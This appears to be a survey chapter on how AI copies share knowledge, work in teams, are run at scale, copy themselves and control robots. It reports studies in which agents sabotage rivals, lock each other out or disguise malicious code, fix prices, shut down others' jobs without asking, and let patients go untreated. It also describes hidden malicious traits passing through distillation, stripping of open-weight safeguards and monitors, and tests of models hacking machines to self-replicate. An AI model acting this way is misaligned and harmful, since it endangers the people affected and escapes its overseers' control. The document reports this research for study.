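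A mistake that one copy learns also spreads to the others. To guard against careless or dishonest participants, Covenant's organisers used a program to test whether each update improved the model on a small sample of data. The program penalised any participant whose update helped more on random text than on its assigned text, since that suggested the participant had copied someone else's work. The organisers also scaled the updates so that no single one could dominate the average.

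### Merging models that trained apart

All of these copies started from identical weights and averaged them often during training. Merging combines models only after they have finished training separately. McMahan and colleagues averaged the weights of two small networks that had learned to read handwritten digits from different examples. The resulting network was better than either original if both had started from the same random weights, but far worse than both if they had started from different ones.

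The cause is the mismatch that the previous section illustrated with the swapped French and German detectors. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reordered the units of one image classifier to line up with those of another before averaging. This worked well for wide networks, which have many units in each layer, and less well for narrow ones. Reordering can't help when two models have different designs, because their weights don't correspond one to one.

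Merging is much more reliable among models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a large image model many times with different settings and averaged the resulting models, adding each one only if it improved the average. The merged model beat the best individual one and took no more compute to run. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) studied what goes wrong when the models have learned different tasks. One problem is the cancellation in the third column of the toy example, where one task pushes a weight up and another pushes it down. They discard the small changes, choose the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and average only the changes in that direction, so some of what was learned from the overruled tasks is still lost.

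So a company could fine-tune one copy of its model on tax law and another on employment law and have a fair chance of merging them. It couldn't do this with a competitor's model.

### Distillation and hidden traits

Distillation works between any two models, because the student needs only the teacher's outputs. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 mistakes on a standard test. A smaller network made 146 mistakes when trained on the correct labels alone, but only 74 when also trained to match the probabilities the large network gave to each possible digit. Those probabilities can show, for example, that a particular 2 looks a little like a 3. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After they corrected its bias against answering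 "3", it recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test.

The method still works at a much larger scale. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) trained a 32-billion-weight model on worked solutions from its much larger R1 model. The smaller model then solved 72.6 per cent of the problems from a hard mathematics competition, compared with R1's 79.8 per cent. When the same small model learned by trial and error instead, it reached 47 per cent and needed more computing power.

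In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found that distillation can pass on traits nobody meant to pass on. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and used a program to discard any output that wasn't purely numerical. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the sequences. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. In a more worrying version, the teacher had become generally malicious after the researchers trained it to write insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but students trained on the rest still gave malicious answers to nearly 10 per cent of ordinary questions, compared with under 1 per cent for students of normal teachers.

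The traits generally failed to pass when teacher and student came from different base models, which rules out the explanation that the numbers contained a code any model could learn. Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that suggests how the traits pass. If teacher and student start from the same weights, and the teacher has moved a short distance from them, then a small step by the student towards the teacher's outputs, on any data, can't take it further from the teacher overall and will usually bring it closer. The data hardly matters because both models turn weights into outputs in the same way. The proof covers only one small step, while real distillation takes many, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof.

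Closely related models pick up each other's habits through data that looks harmless, even when the data is filtered by its meaning. This uncomfortable finding strengthens the claim that all copies can know what one copy learns.

### Learning on the job

So far the learning has all taken place in training. Most deployed models keep the same weights while they work, so whatever an agent learns while working is in its context (the text the model takes in with each request) or in notes it can read back later. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments from the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as differing only in their context, the agent code around them and the underlying model. In the studies of AI teams that followed that autumn, the agents also shared messages and files and kept their weights unchanged.

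The obvious alternative is to keep training the model as it works, but this can make it forget earlier skills. A network stores many skills in the same weights, so a change that helps with a new task can damage what it learned before. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network to add one to a number and then to add two, and it quickly lost the ability to add one.

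Larger models have the same trouble. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a language model new facts and then retested it on questions it could answer before. Its score on the old questions fell by 89 per cent when training could change all the weights, and by 71 per cent with LoRA, a popular method that trains a small set of added weights. Their method gives the model a large bank of memory slots and updates only the few that the new facts use much more than ordinary text does. With this method, the score fell by 11 per cent and the model learned just as many new facts.

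An 11 per cent loss might be acceptable once, but an agent that learned every day would need to lose far less each time. If each update removed 11 per cent of the remaining score, less than a third of the original would be left after ten updates. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old material with the new, and Lidin and colleagues made a quarter of Covenant's final training data ordinary web text for this reason. This is practical for a laboratory preparing a new version of a model, but much less practical for an agent that has just learned one small fact, such as when a client prefers to be telephoned.

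As of late 2026, deployed copies seem to learn from their work mainly by writing notes, and their makers can train later versions on what happened. Notes are easy to copy, so all the copies can, in a weak sense, know what one has learned. But each copy has to reread the notes for every task, and it can have a fact available without using it. Anthropic tested this by asking groups of four agents to choose between, say, two job candidates. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the worse candidate, but the facts that showed the other was better were each known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups built on Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups built on the other models between 17 and 36 per cent. Groups of people make the same mistake because they spend their discussions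 on what everybody already knows.

### When more copies help

Genewein and colleagues name large collectives of agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. There is some evidence that agents achieve more in groups. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The group found 266 flaws, while agents that worked alone on assigned sections of code found 21. The agents on the forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents also used techniques that others had posted on a message board, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

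The comparison is tilted in the group's favor, however, because the group processed 27 million tokens, against 6.5 million for the independent agents, and about half of the flaws it found were in code that the independent agents had no instructions to search. In the code that both searched, the group found roughly five flaws per million tokens and the independent agents about three, which Anthropic regards as comparable. Only 12 flaws were found by both, so running both methods would have found far more than running either one.

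Searching for flaws also suits large groups of agents unusually well, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't hinder the others' searches. In a second experiment, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together. With two of the older models, the share of proposed changes that made it into the finished program fell steeply as the groups grew, because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts by rarely editing each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared code and got most of its changes accepted, though all the games, including its own, were bad.

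### The trouble with being alike

Copies tend to do the same thing in the same situation. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". In another test, Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a system with limited capacity, and they all flooded it with automated requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

This similarity is harmless, or even useful, when all the agents should act alike. Anthropic's agents quickly fixed prices in a simulated market, and when the researchers took away their private channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings. Similarity is a handicap when a group has to split up. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could finish eight jobs only if at least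 six agents chose resource A and at least two chose B. If all nine reason identically, they choose the same resource and the group fails. The researchers gave each agent a different random number, unrelated to the task. In one set of runs, the total number of requests for A was almost the same as without the numbers (158 out of 216, against 160), but the mix of choices within each group changed, and nine of the 24 groups completed all eight jobs.

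Discussion doesn't always help. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* reports that teams tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and that larger teams did so more. Compromising made it harder for a hostile member to mislead the team, but it also wasted the expert's knowledge.

Being copies of the same model does not guarantee that agents will co-operate. Anthropic told three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, but did not tell them about one another. They soon began to sabotage each other's work, in some cases by locking rivals out of the machine or disguising malicious code as another agent's. In most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or was never resolved. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others.

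### Teams with a shared task

A fairer test gives every agent the same task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared one agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the job into eight parts for the programmers, who had no contact with each other. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

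No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even a perfect program had to treat 27 of them, at an average cost of $1,445. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed. Over about 30 runs of each arrangement, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams of Mythos Preview agents than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, which involved a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is evidently a poor guide to how a team will behave.

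Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from studies of human bystanders. Using another model to read the agents' transcripts, they found that teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The explanation is weaker for the news recommender, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap in only one model.

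Reviewing each other's code and talking in a group chat did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write a safety specification first. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to the level of a single agent.

### Agents with different users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person but drew on the same resource. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings: researchers who share a computing budget, programmers who share a queue for testing code, patients who need urgent appointments at a full clinic, and friends who order a meal or book a trip together. In each, the paper compared one agent acting for everybody with a team of one agent per person. The table gives two Claude models' scores,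 as a percentage of the best achievable result, when the agents in the team could exchange messages.

| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic, facts in one call | 83 | 71 | 89 | 85 |
| Clinic, facts over several calls | 85 | 70 | 60 | 45 |

In the fourth setting, one friend made a special request, and the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the team did. The request was nearly always sent, but it was in an agent's context when that agent placed the order in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

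As the number of researchers sharing a budget rose from four to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents built on some other companies' models instead shut down or cut back others' jobs several times per run without asking. Direct messaging could also lower scores. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams that shared only patient notes scored 81 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for teams whose members could also message each other.

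These comparisons favor the single agent, because it sees everyone's requests and the job is small enough for it to handle alone. They show that copies do considerably worse when they divide up a job that one of them could have done, a loss that the idea of a frictionless "copy clan" leaves out. They don't show that one copy is generally better than many, since a single agent could not have searched 15 software projects as quickly as 45 agents could.

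Simple rules recovered much of the lost performance. At the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from any caller and to book before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's score rose from 71 to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84. For group orders, blocking payment until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 per cent of the runs that had failed with Opus 5, compared with 46 per cent for simply trying again. The owner of a thousand agents can add such rules to all their instructions at once, whereas a human organisation would have to train its staff one at a time.

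But each setting needed a different rule, and someone had to find it and have the authority to impose it. Limiting payment to a team leader did not help with the group orders, although having a leader helped a great deal with the computing budget. Agents that belong to different people may have no common owner to appoint a leader. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that most agent teams depend on elaborate prompts and that developers will eventually train models for teamwork directly. If they succeed, today's teams will look clumsy, but two agents with incompatible instructions would still have a reason for conflict.

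## Measurements of how easily AI models are copied, moved and run

A researcher who wants 45 agents for an experiment can start 45 processes at little cost. Cost matters much more if software minds are to outnumber people. Engineers have measured most of the relevant quantities. Sending a model to another machine costs very little, but running it there takes chips, memory and electricity, which limit the number of copies.

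### Sending a trillion weights

Consider a model with a trillion weights that take up one byte each. The file is one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A fast data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, or 10¹¹ bits, a second, so the transfer takes

8 × 10¹² / 10¹¹ = 80 seconds.

This assumes that nothing else is using the link and that the storage at both ends keeps up. The same file would take about 22 hours over a 100-megabit home connection. Over a given connection, the time depends only on the size of the file, so a model that took months to train moves as quickly as an untrained one of the same size.

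Real models can be quicker or slower to send. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) assumes half a byte per weight for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, which would cut the transfer to 40 seconds. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes tests of chips running its successor, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and puts that model in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would take just under four minutes to send.

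### How many copies a data centre can run

Once the weights have arrived, the chips have to do arithmetic for every token the model writes. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each deliver 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, and its model needs 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The company can produce

100,000 × 10¹⁴ / (4 × 10¹¹) = 25 million tokens a second,

which is enough for 500,000 copies that each write 50 tokens a second.

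A data centre of this size is no longer exceptional. Capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's rated speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI gives the record in September 2024 as 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest data centre now known to Epoch AI has about 700,000, enough for 3.5 million copies on the same assumptions. The assumed output per chip is only about 5 per cent of the H100's rating, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Chips usually fall far short of their ratings when generating text, because they spend much of the time fetching weights from memory.

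The answer also depends on the model. Each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition per token, so 4 × 10¹¹ operations per token correspond to 200 billion weights in use, regardless of how many weights the model has in total. The table varies only the model and keeps the same 100,000 chips.

| Weights in use per token | Operations per token | Tokens per second | Copies at 50 tokens a second |
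|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion (Kimi K2.6) | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 156 million | 3.1 million |
| 49 billion (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ | 102 million | 2.0 million |
| 200 billion (the example) | 4 × 10¹¹ | 25 million | 500,000 |
| 1 trillion | 2 × 10¹² | 5 million | 100,000 |

Benchmarks provide a check on the table's first row. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — H200 vs MI355X* reports 792 tokens a second from each Nvidia H200 chip when every user receives 48 a second. If those are all output tokens, 100,000 H200s would run about 1.65 million copies at that speed, roughly half the number in the table. Epoch AI estimates a higher rate for newer chips, at 400,000 tokens a second for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s with short prompts, or about 5,600 per chip.

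Copies on the same rack also share one set of weights. To write the next token of Kimi K2.6, a GB200 rack has to read all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory. At the rated speed this takes about 0.9 milliseconds, whether the rack is running one copy or several hundred. In Epoch AI's idealised model, total output keeps rising until the rack is running about 870 copies, when arithmetic becomes the limit. A nearly empty rack can therefore run a second copy with almost no loss of speed. On a full rack, each new copy slows down the others, and an owner who wants more copies at the same speed needs more chips.

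### Long prompts and long reasoning

Each copy also stores intermediate results for every token it has read, so it doesn't have to recalculate them. For Kimi K2.6, this store takes up about 280 megabytes after 8,500 tokens and grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A coding agent with 128,000 tokens of files and notes would need more than four gigabytes. The chips have to read the whole store each time the agent writes a token, and they also have to process a much longer prompt at the start.

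Epoch AI estimated how much text 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, could write if they all ran Kimi K2.6. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 1,000, they could write 20 billion tokens a second, enough for 570 million copies writing 35 tokens a second each. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, they could write only 500 million tokens a second, enough for 14 million copies at the same speed. The length of the prompt changes the number of copies fortyfold, slightly more than the whole range of model sizes in the table. The lower figure is more realistic for AI agents, which read a lot and write little.

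Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which reduces the number of answers the copies can finish in a given time. If each copy writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning for a 500-token answer, the data centre in the example can still run 500,000 copies (ignoring the extra memory), but each answer takes three and a half minutes instead of ten seconds. The data centre therefore finishes about 2,400 answers a second instead of 50,000.

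### Speed compared with human reading and writing

In May 2026, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 wrote 30 to 35 tokens a second, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 50 to 60. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so 50 tokens a second is about 2,250 words a minute. An adult typically reads about 240 words a minute and types about 45. These models write several times faster than people read and roughly 30 to 60 times faster than people type, which is well below Hinton's estimate of a speed advantage in the thousands. The comparison with typing also favors the machines, because people do most of their thinking without typing, while a reasoning model has to write out much of its thinking.

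The gap in reading is much larger, because a model can process all the words of a prompt in parallel. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB200 rack processes an 8,000-token prompt in about 1.5 milliseconds, while a person would need 25 minutes to read the same text. Users get far less than this speed because requests queue and data has to move between machines. Quilici and colleagues consider it normal to wait 0.2 to 5 seconds for the first token in systems that serve agents. Even with a five-second wait, the model would be 300 times faster than the human reader.

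Owners can run more copies of a model on the same chip by running each copy more slowly. On the H200, slowing each copy of Kimi from 48 to 32 tokens a second raises the chip's total output from 792 to 949 tokens a second, enough for about 30 copies instead of 16 or 17. A company in a hurry might prefer fewer, faster copies, especially if each step of the work depends on the one before.

### More chips and cheaper tokens

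The world's AI chips had the computing power of 15 million H100s as of January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. They could run 75 million copies of the model in the worked example if they did nothing else. Epoch AI estimates that the total tripled in 2025. It also reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

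Capacity for running AI agents is growing faster than computing power, so counting chips understates it. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that this capacity had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Demand may be growing faster still. In May, Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processes had been growing about tenfold a year, and concluded that a shortage was probably near. In a shortage, people who already have chips can still make many copies of a model, while everyone else has to pay more.

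The cost of a given AI ability is also falling. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year, because hardware improves 1.5-fold and methods improve threefold. Prices for a fixed test score have fallen faster, by 5 to 13 times a year in the studies they cite, partly because sellers compete. Epoch AI's range is 9 to 900 times a year, depending on the level of performance. The fourfold figure is the safest to extrapolate, since price wars end and spectacular drops on a few tests are weak evidence about other tests. If that rate held, a job that needs $1 billion of compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

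An AI copy that writes continuously at 50 tokens a second produces 180,000 tokens an hour. Kimi K2.6's maker charged $4 per million output tokens in May 2026, which comes to 72 cents an hour. GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much, or $5.40 an hour. Users also pay for the tokens their agents read, and the costs add up when one person runs many agents. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens.

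Genewein and colleagues also consider what would happen if spending on chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year. They estimate that this, together with the technical gains, would raise effective compute (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods) about tenfold a year. After ten years, ten billion copies could run for every one that can run today, which is more than the human population. This is a calculation, not a forecast, and its weak point is the assumed growth in spending. At 2.5-fold a year, spending would grow about 9,500-fold in ten years. Even if it started at $100 billion a year, it would end at several times the world's current economic output. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect that electricity, capital or economic growth could constrain compute. The estimate without growth in spending is easier to believe, and it still gives a millionfold fall in cost over the decade.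 But it applies to models with today's abilities, and the best models of 2036 may need far more compute per copy.

### What ties a model to its hardware

The same weights can in principle run on any computer, but in practice the machine first needs enough memory to hold them. Quilici and colleagues note that Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a single server with Nvidia's B200 chips, so its operators must spread the weights over several servers. The chips then exchange results for every token, which requires very fast links between them. A thousand ordinary office computers might have enough memory in total, but they would spend nearly all their time waiting for data from one another.

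Software also ties a model to particular chips, though less obviously. Each type of chip needs its own finely tuned programs for the main calculations, and a model may run very badly until someone has written them. AMD's MI355X chips could run Kimi K3 on short prompts from the day of its release, but the standard software was unusable for long agent sessions in the first week. On another model, Qwen3.5 397B, Nvidia's chips performed more than 20 times better than AMD's at the same speed per user. These gaps can close quickly, and new ones can open. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, AMD's chip matched Nvidia's B200 for value until August 2026, when better software put the B200 ahead. Moving a large model to unfamiliar hardware therefore takes some weeks of engineering, which is a nuisance for its owner but a very different kind of obstacle from the one that keeps a person's knowledge in one brain.

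Electricity is harder to get. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. The data centre with 700,000 H100-equivalents has about 1.1 gigawatts of power, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At five copies per chip, as in the worked example, each copy uses a little over 300 watts, about ten times Hinton's figure for a brain.

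Epoch AI found that five companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024, and that Nvidia's chips make up over 60 per cent of the total. Even OpenAI rents its computing power, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anyone who wants to run a million copies of a large model therefore needs the co-operation of a few suppliers, which affects who would hold power over such copies.

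### Copies that nobody can recall

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their leading models but keep the weights on servers they control. They can therefore correct a fault in every copy at once or withdraw a model. Other developers publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run, alter and share these open-weight models. The developer can remove the file from its own website but can't delete the copies others have downloaded.

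The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that users can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals and switch off any separate program that monitors it. If someone finds a new way around the model's safeguards, the developer can't fix the copies already in circulation.

Open-weight models are usually somewhat weaker than the best closed ones, but they catch up within months. AISI put the lag at four to eight months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put it at four months since January 2026, slightly longer than in the previous autumn. For hacking and related skills, Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate is six to seven months. If developers keep publishing models at this rate, a closed model's dangerous capabilities will be available about half a year later in open-weight models,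 which cannot be recalled. The need for hardware slows the spread of the largest models, but it slows small models less, and those are improving too.

### Tests of whether models can copy themselves

In all of these cases a person makes the copies, but several groups have tested whether a model could do it alone. AISI's RepliBench (2025) divided the job into 20 families of tasks, covering obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, installing them on another machine and keeping them running there. In 15 of the 20 families, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts at a task. When AISI counted only the hardest versions of the tasks, that number fell to 9.

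On 11 of the evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 per cent. They did best at the early stages and struggled to install themselves and stay in place. The tasks were simplified, and AISI cautions that a model could pass every part of the test and still fail to combine them in the real world, where it would also have to avoid detection.

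In May 2026, Palisade Research, an American non-profit, tested whether AI models could hack into computers with deliberately planted security flaws and copy themselves onto them. According to *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B made a working copy of itself in 19 per cent of attempts. The newer Qwen3.6-27B, which is less than a quarter of the size and runs on one high-end graphics chip, did so in 33 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, but they installed copies of Qwen because their own weights aren't public. The results for these closed models therefore measure skill at breaking in and installing software. To copy themselves, they would also need to obtain their own weights.

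Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the best score for Anthropic's models on this test had been 6 per cent a year earlier. Outside experts told the magazine that real companies would probably notice the traffic. The weights in one test filled 119 gigabytes, which would take about ten seconds to transfer over a 100-gigabit link and more than two and a half hours over a 100-megabit link. A model as large as Mythos would also need machines that few victims own.

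That objection has less force for small models. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study from October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) got a 9-billion-weight model to set up a running model on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the separate steps of copying themselves onto household devices such as TV boxes, but made mistakes when they had to do all the steps in order. The open-weight GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests, from which the researchers had removed some security steps (KSL, *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns*). GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, far too many for a TV box. Zhou and Freeman extrapolated that small models would reach its level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their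 past rate.

Such copies would spread slowly, doubling over days, but they would be hard to shut down because there would be no central machine to switch off. If they doubled every three days and nobody interfered, one copy would become a million in two months, though each would be a small model on a slow device. The tests measure only the ability to replicate. Palisade's researchers told the models to do it, and as of December 2025 AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted.

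## Evidence from robots on physical ability

A copy of an AI model on a server can write, calculate and send messages, but it needs a robot or a willing person to lift anything. The lists of digital advantages are mostly about thinking, and the report by Genewein and colleagues leaves out forecasts about robotics.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark sorts life by how much of itself it can redesign. A bacterium can redesign neither its body (its hardware) nor its behaviour (its software), so both have to evolve. People can redesign much of their software, for example by learning a language, but can change their bodies only in limited ways, such as with pacemakers and artificial knees. A third kind of life could redesign both. AI models already have a little of this flexibility, although people do the redesigning. An owner can install the same weights in a small robot arm, a large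 one and a humanoid, run them all at once, and train the next version on everything they did.

### From camera images to movements

Most recent general-purpose robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, which can already recognise everyday objects such as a fridge. They then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, most of them made while people controlled the robots remotely.

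Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a five-billion-weight model that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026. The model receives recent camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and a prompt such as "open the fridge door". Its larger part interprets all this, and a smaller part produces a short sequence of commands. The robot carries out the first few, and then the model takes in new images and produces another sequence. In training, the developers adjust the weights to maximise

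log π(a | o, C),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the movements a that the recorded robot made, o is what the robot had observed, and C is the prompt. The prompt can also contain a generated picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and a score for the quality of the recording. The scores let the developers include clumsy attempts in training and still ask for good ones in use.

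Different bodies need different commands for the same action. Suppose a robot's upper arm and forearm are each 30 centimetres long, and its hand has to reach a point 30 centimetres in front of its shoulder and 30 above it. The robot can point its upper arm straight up and bend its elbow forward by 90 degrees. To reach the same point, a robot whose upper arm and forearm are each 50 centimetres long has to tilt its upper arm about 20 degrees back from vertical and bend its elbow by about 130. If it copied the smaller robot's angles, its hand would end up 20 centimetres too far forward and 20 too high.

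One solution is to specify what the hand should do and let each robot's own software work out the joint angles. The models in *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) output seven numbers for every arm: three for the hand's position, three for its orientation and one for how far the gripper is open. Ai and colleagues found no clear benefit from this approach in their earlier models, and the model in their transfer tests commanded the joints directly.

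### Skills that cross between bodies

Cross-embodiment transfer means using what a model learned on one robot body to control a different one. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that testing a familiar robot in an unfamiliar kitchen shows whether the model can handle a new scene, not a new body. "Zero-shot" transfer, or success without further training, can also describe two different cases. The model may have trained on the robot but not the task, or it may never have controlled that kind of robot.

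Early evidence came from robots that were already represented in the training data. For *Open X-Embodiment*, researchers from 21 institutions pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, trained models on data from nine arms and ran 3,600 trials. In one test, a machine called the Google Robot attempted skills that were missing from its own data but present in data from another arm, the WidowX. A model trained only on the Google Robot's data succeeded in 27.3 per cent of trials. Adding the other robots' data raised this to 75.8 per cent, and removing just the WidowX data lowered it to 42.8 per cent, so much of the gain came from the WidowX data. But small models couldn't learn well from such varied data. On the Google Robot's own tasks, a model with 35 million weights scored 92 per cent when trained on that robot's data alone and 73 per cent when trained on the pooled data.

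*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes one set of weights that controls two different two-armed robots and the Apollo humanoid. Each two-armed robot could do tasks that only the other had practised, and the humanoid could do tasks from one of the two-armed robots' data. A training method designed to align the different bodies helped the humanoid less, and the team suggests that the humanoid's body may be too different from the others.

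Ai and colleagues ran the most demanding test with a familiar robot. Most of their laundry recordings came from a light two-armed machine, and none came from a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are heavier and harder to operate precisely. The model still folded shirts with the UR5e arms in 80 per cent of attempts. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours' practice on various robots but had never folded a shirt with these arms, succeeded in 80.6 per cent. The model also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas people using the lighter robot had tilted the gripper. The result is impressive, but the people were working by remote control, and most of them could presumably fold a shirt by hand every time.

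Models have more difficulty controlling robots they have never controlled before. *KITE* (2026) observes that standard vision-language-action models do not transfer to bodies outside their training data. Zha (2026), in *LAP*, describes a model that can control new robots with an average success rate of just over 50 per cent, about twice the previous best, because it learned movements as ordinary language instead of robot-specific codes. A camera on a robot's wrist always shows the gripper, so a model trained with one gripper learns to rely on seeing it. Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026), in *Cloak*, masked the gripper in the images, and the model could then use another arm and even a five-fingered hand without any new data. *KITE* uses separate steps to choose where to touch an object and to calculate how to move the joints. Only the second step has to change for a new robot, and the system can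 learn it from a geometrical description of the robot, without demonstrations.

General-purpose models can control robots too. *Robo-Harness K1* (2026) gave an unmodified Gemini model tools for seeing and moving, and the model succeeded in 86 to 90 per cent of trials with three different simulated arms. However, all three arms had the same gripper, and the success rate fell to about 30 per cent on a separate set of two-armed tasks.

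A little practice on a new body helps a great deal. Parada (2026) reports in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that Google DeepMind can adapt its smaller robot model to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), success rose from 6.7 to 53.3 per cent on one new robot and from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent on another as the amount of practice per task increased. The previous version of the model had reached only 6.7 and 33.3 per cent. People can't change bodies this way, but the first robot still failed nearly half the time, which is too often for it to be much use yet.

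Balance and whole-body movement transfer better. *TRACE* (2026) moved a controller from Unitree's 1.32-metre G1 humanoid to the 1.82-metre H2. After brief retraining, the controller completed 96.1 per cent of the test motions on the H2, compared with 97.6 per cent for the original on the G1. A controller trained from scratch was still unusable after the same amount of training.

### Practice in simulation

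Practising on a real robot is slow, and a robot that falls may break. Developers therefore train many controllers in simulation, where a program calculates the forces on a virtual robot and thousands of virtual robots can practise at once. No simulation gets friction, motor delays or the bending of cloth exactly right, so developers often vary such properties at random during training. The controller then learns to handle a range of conditions that is meant to include those of the real world.

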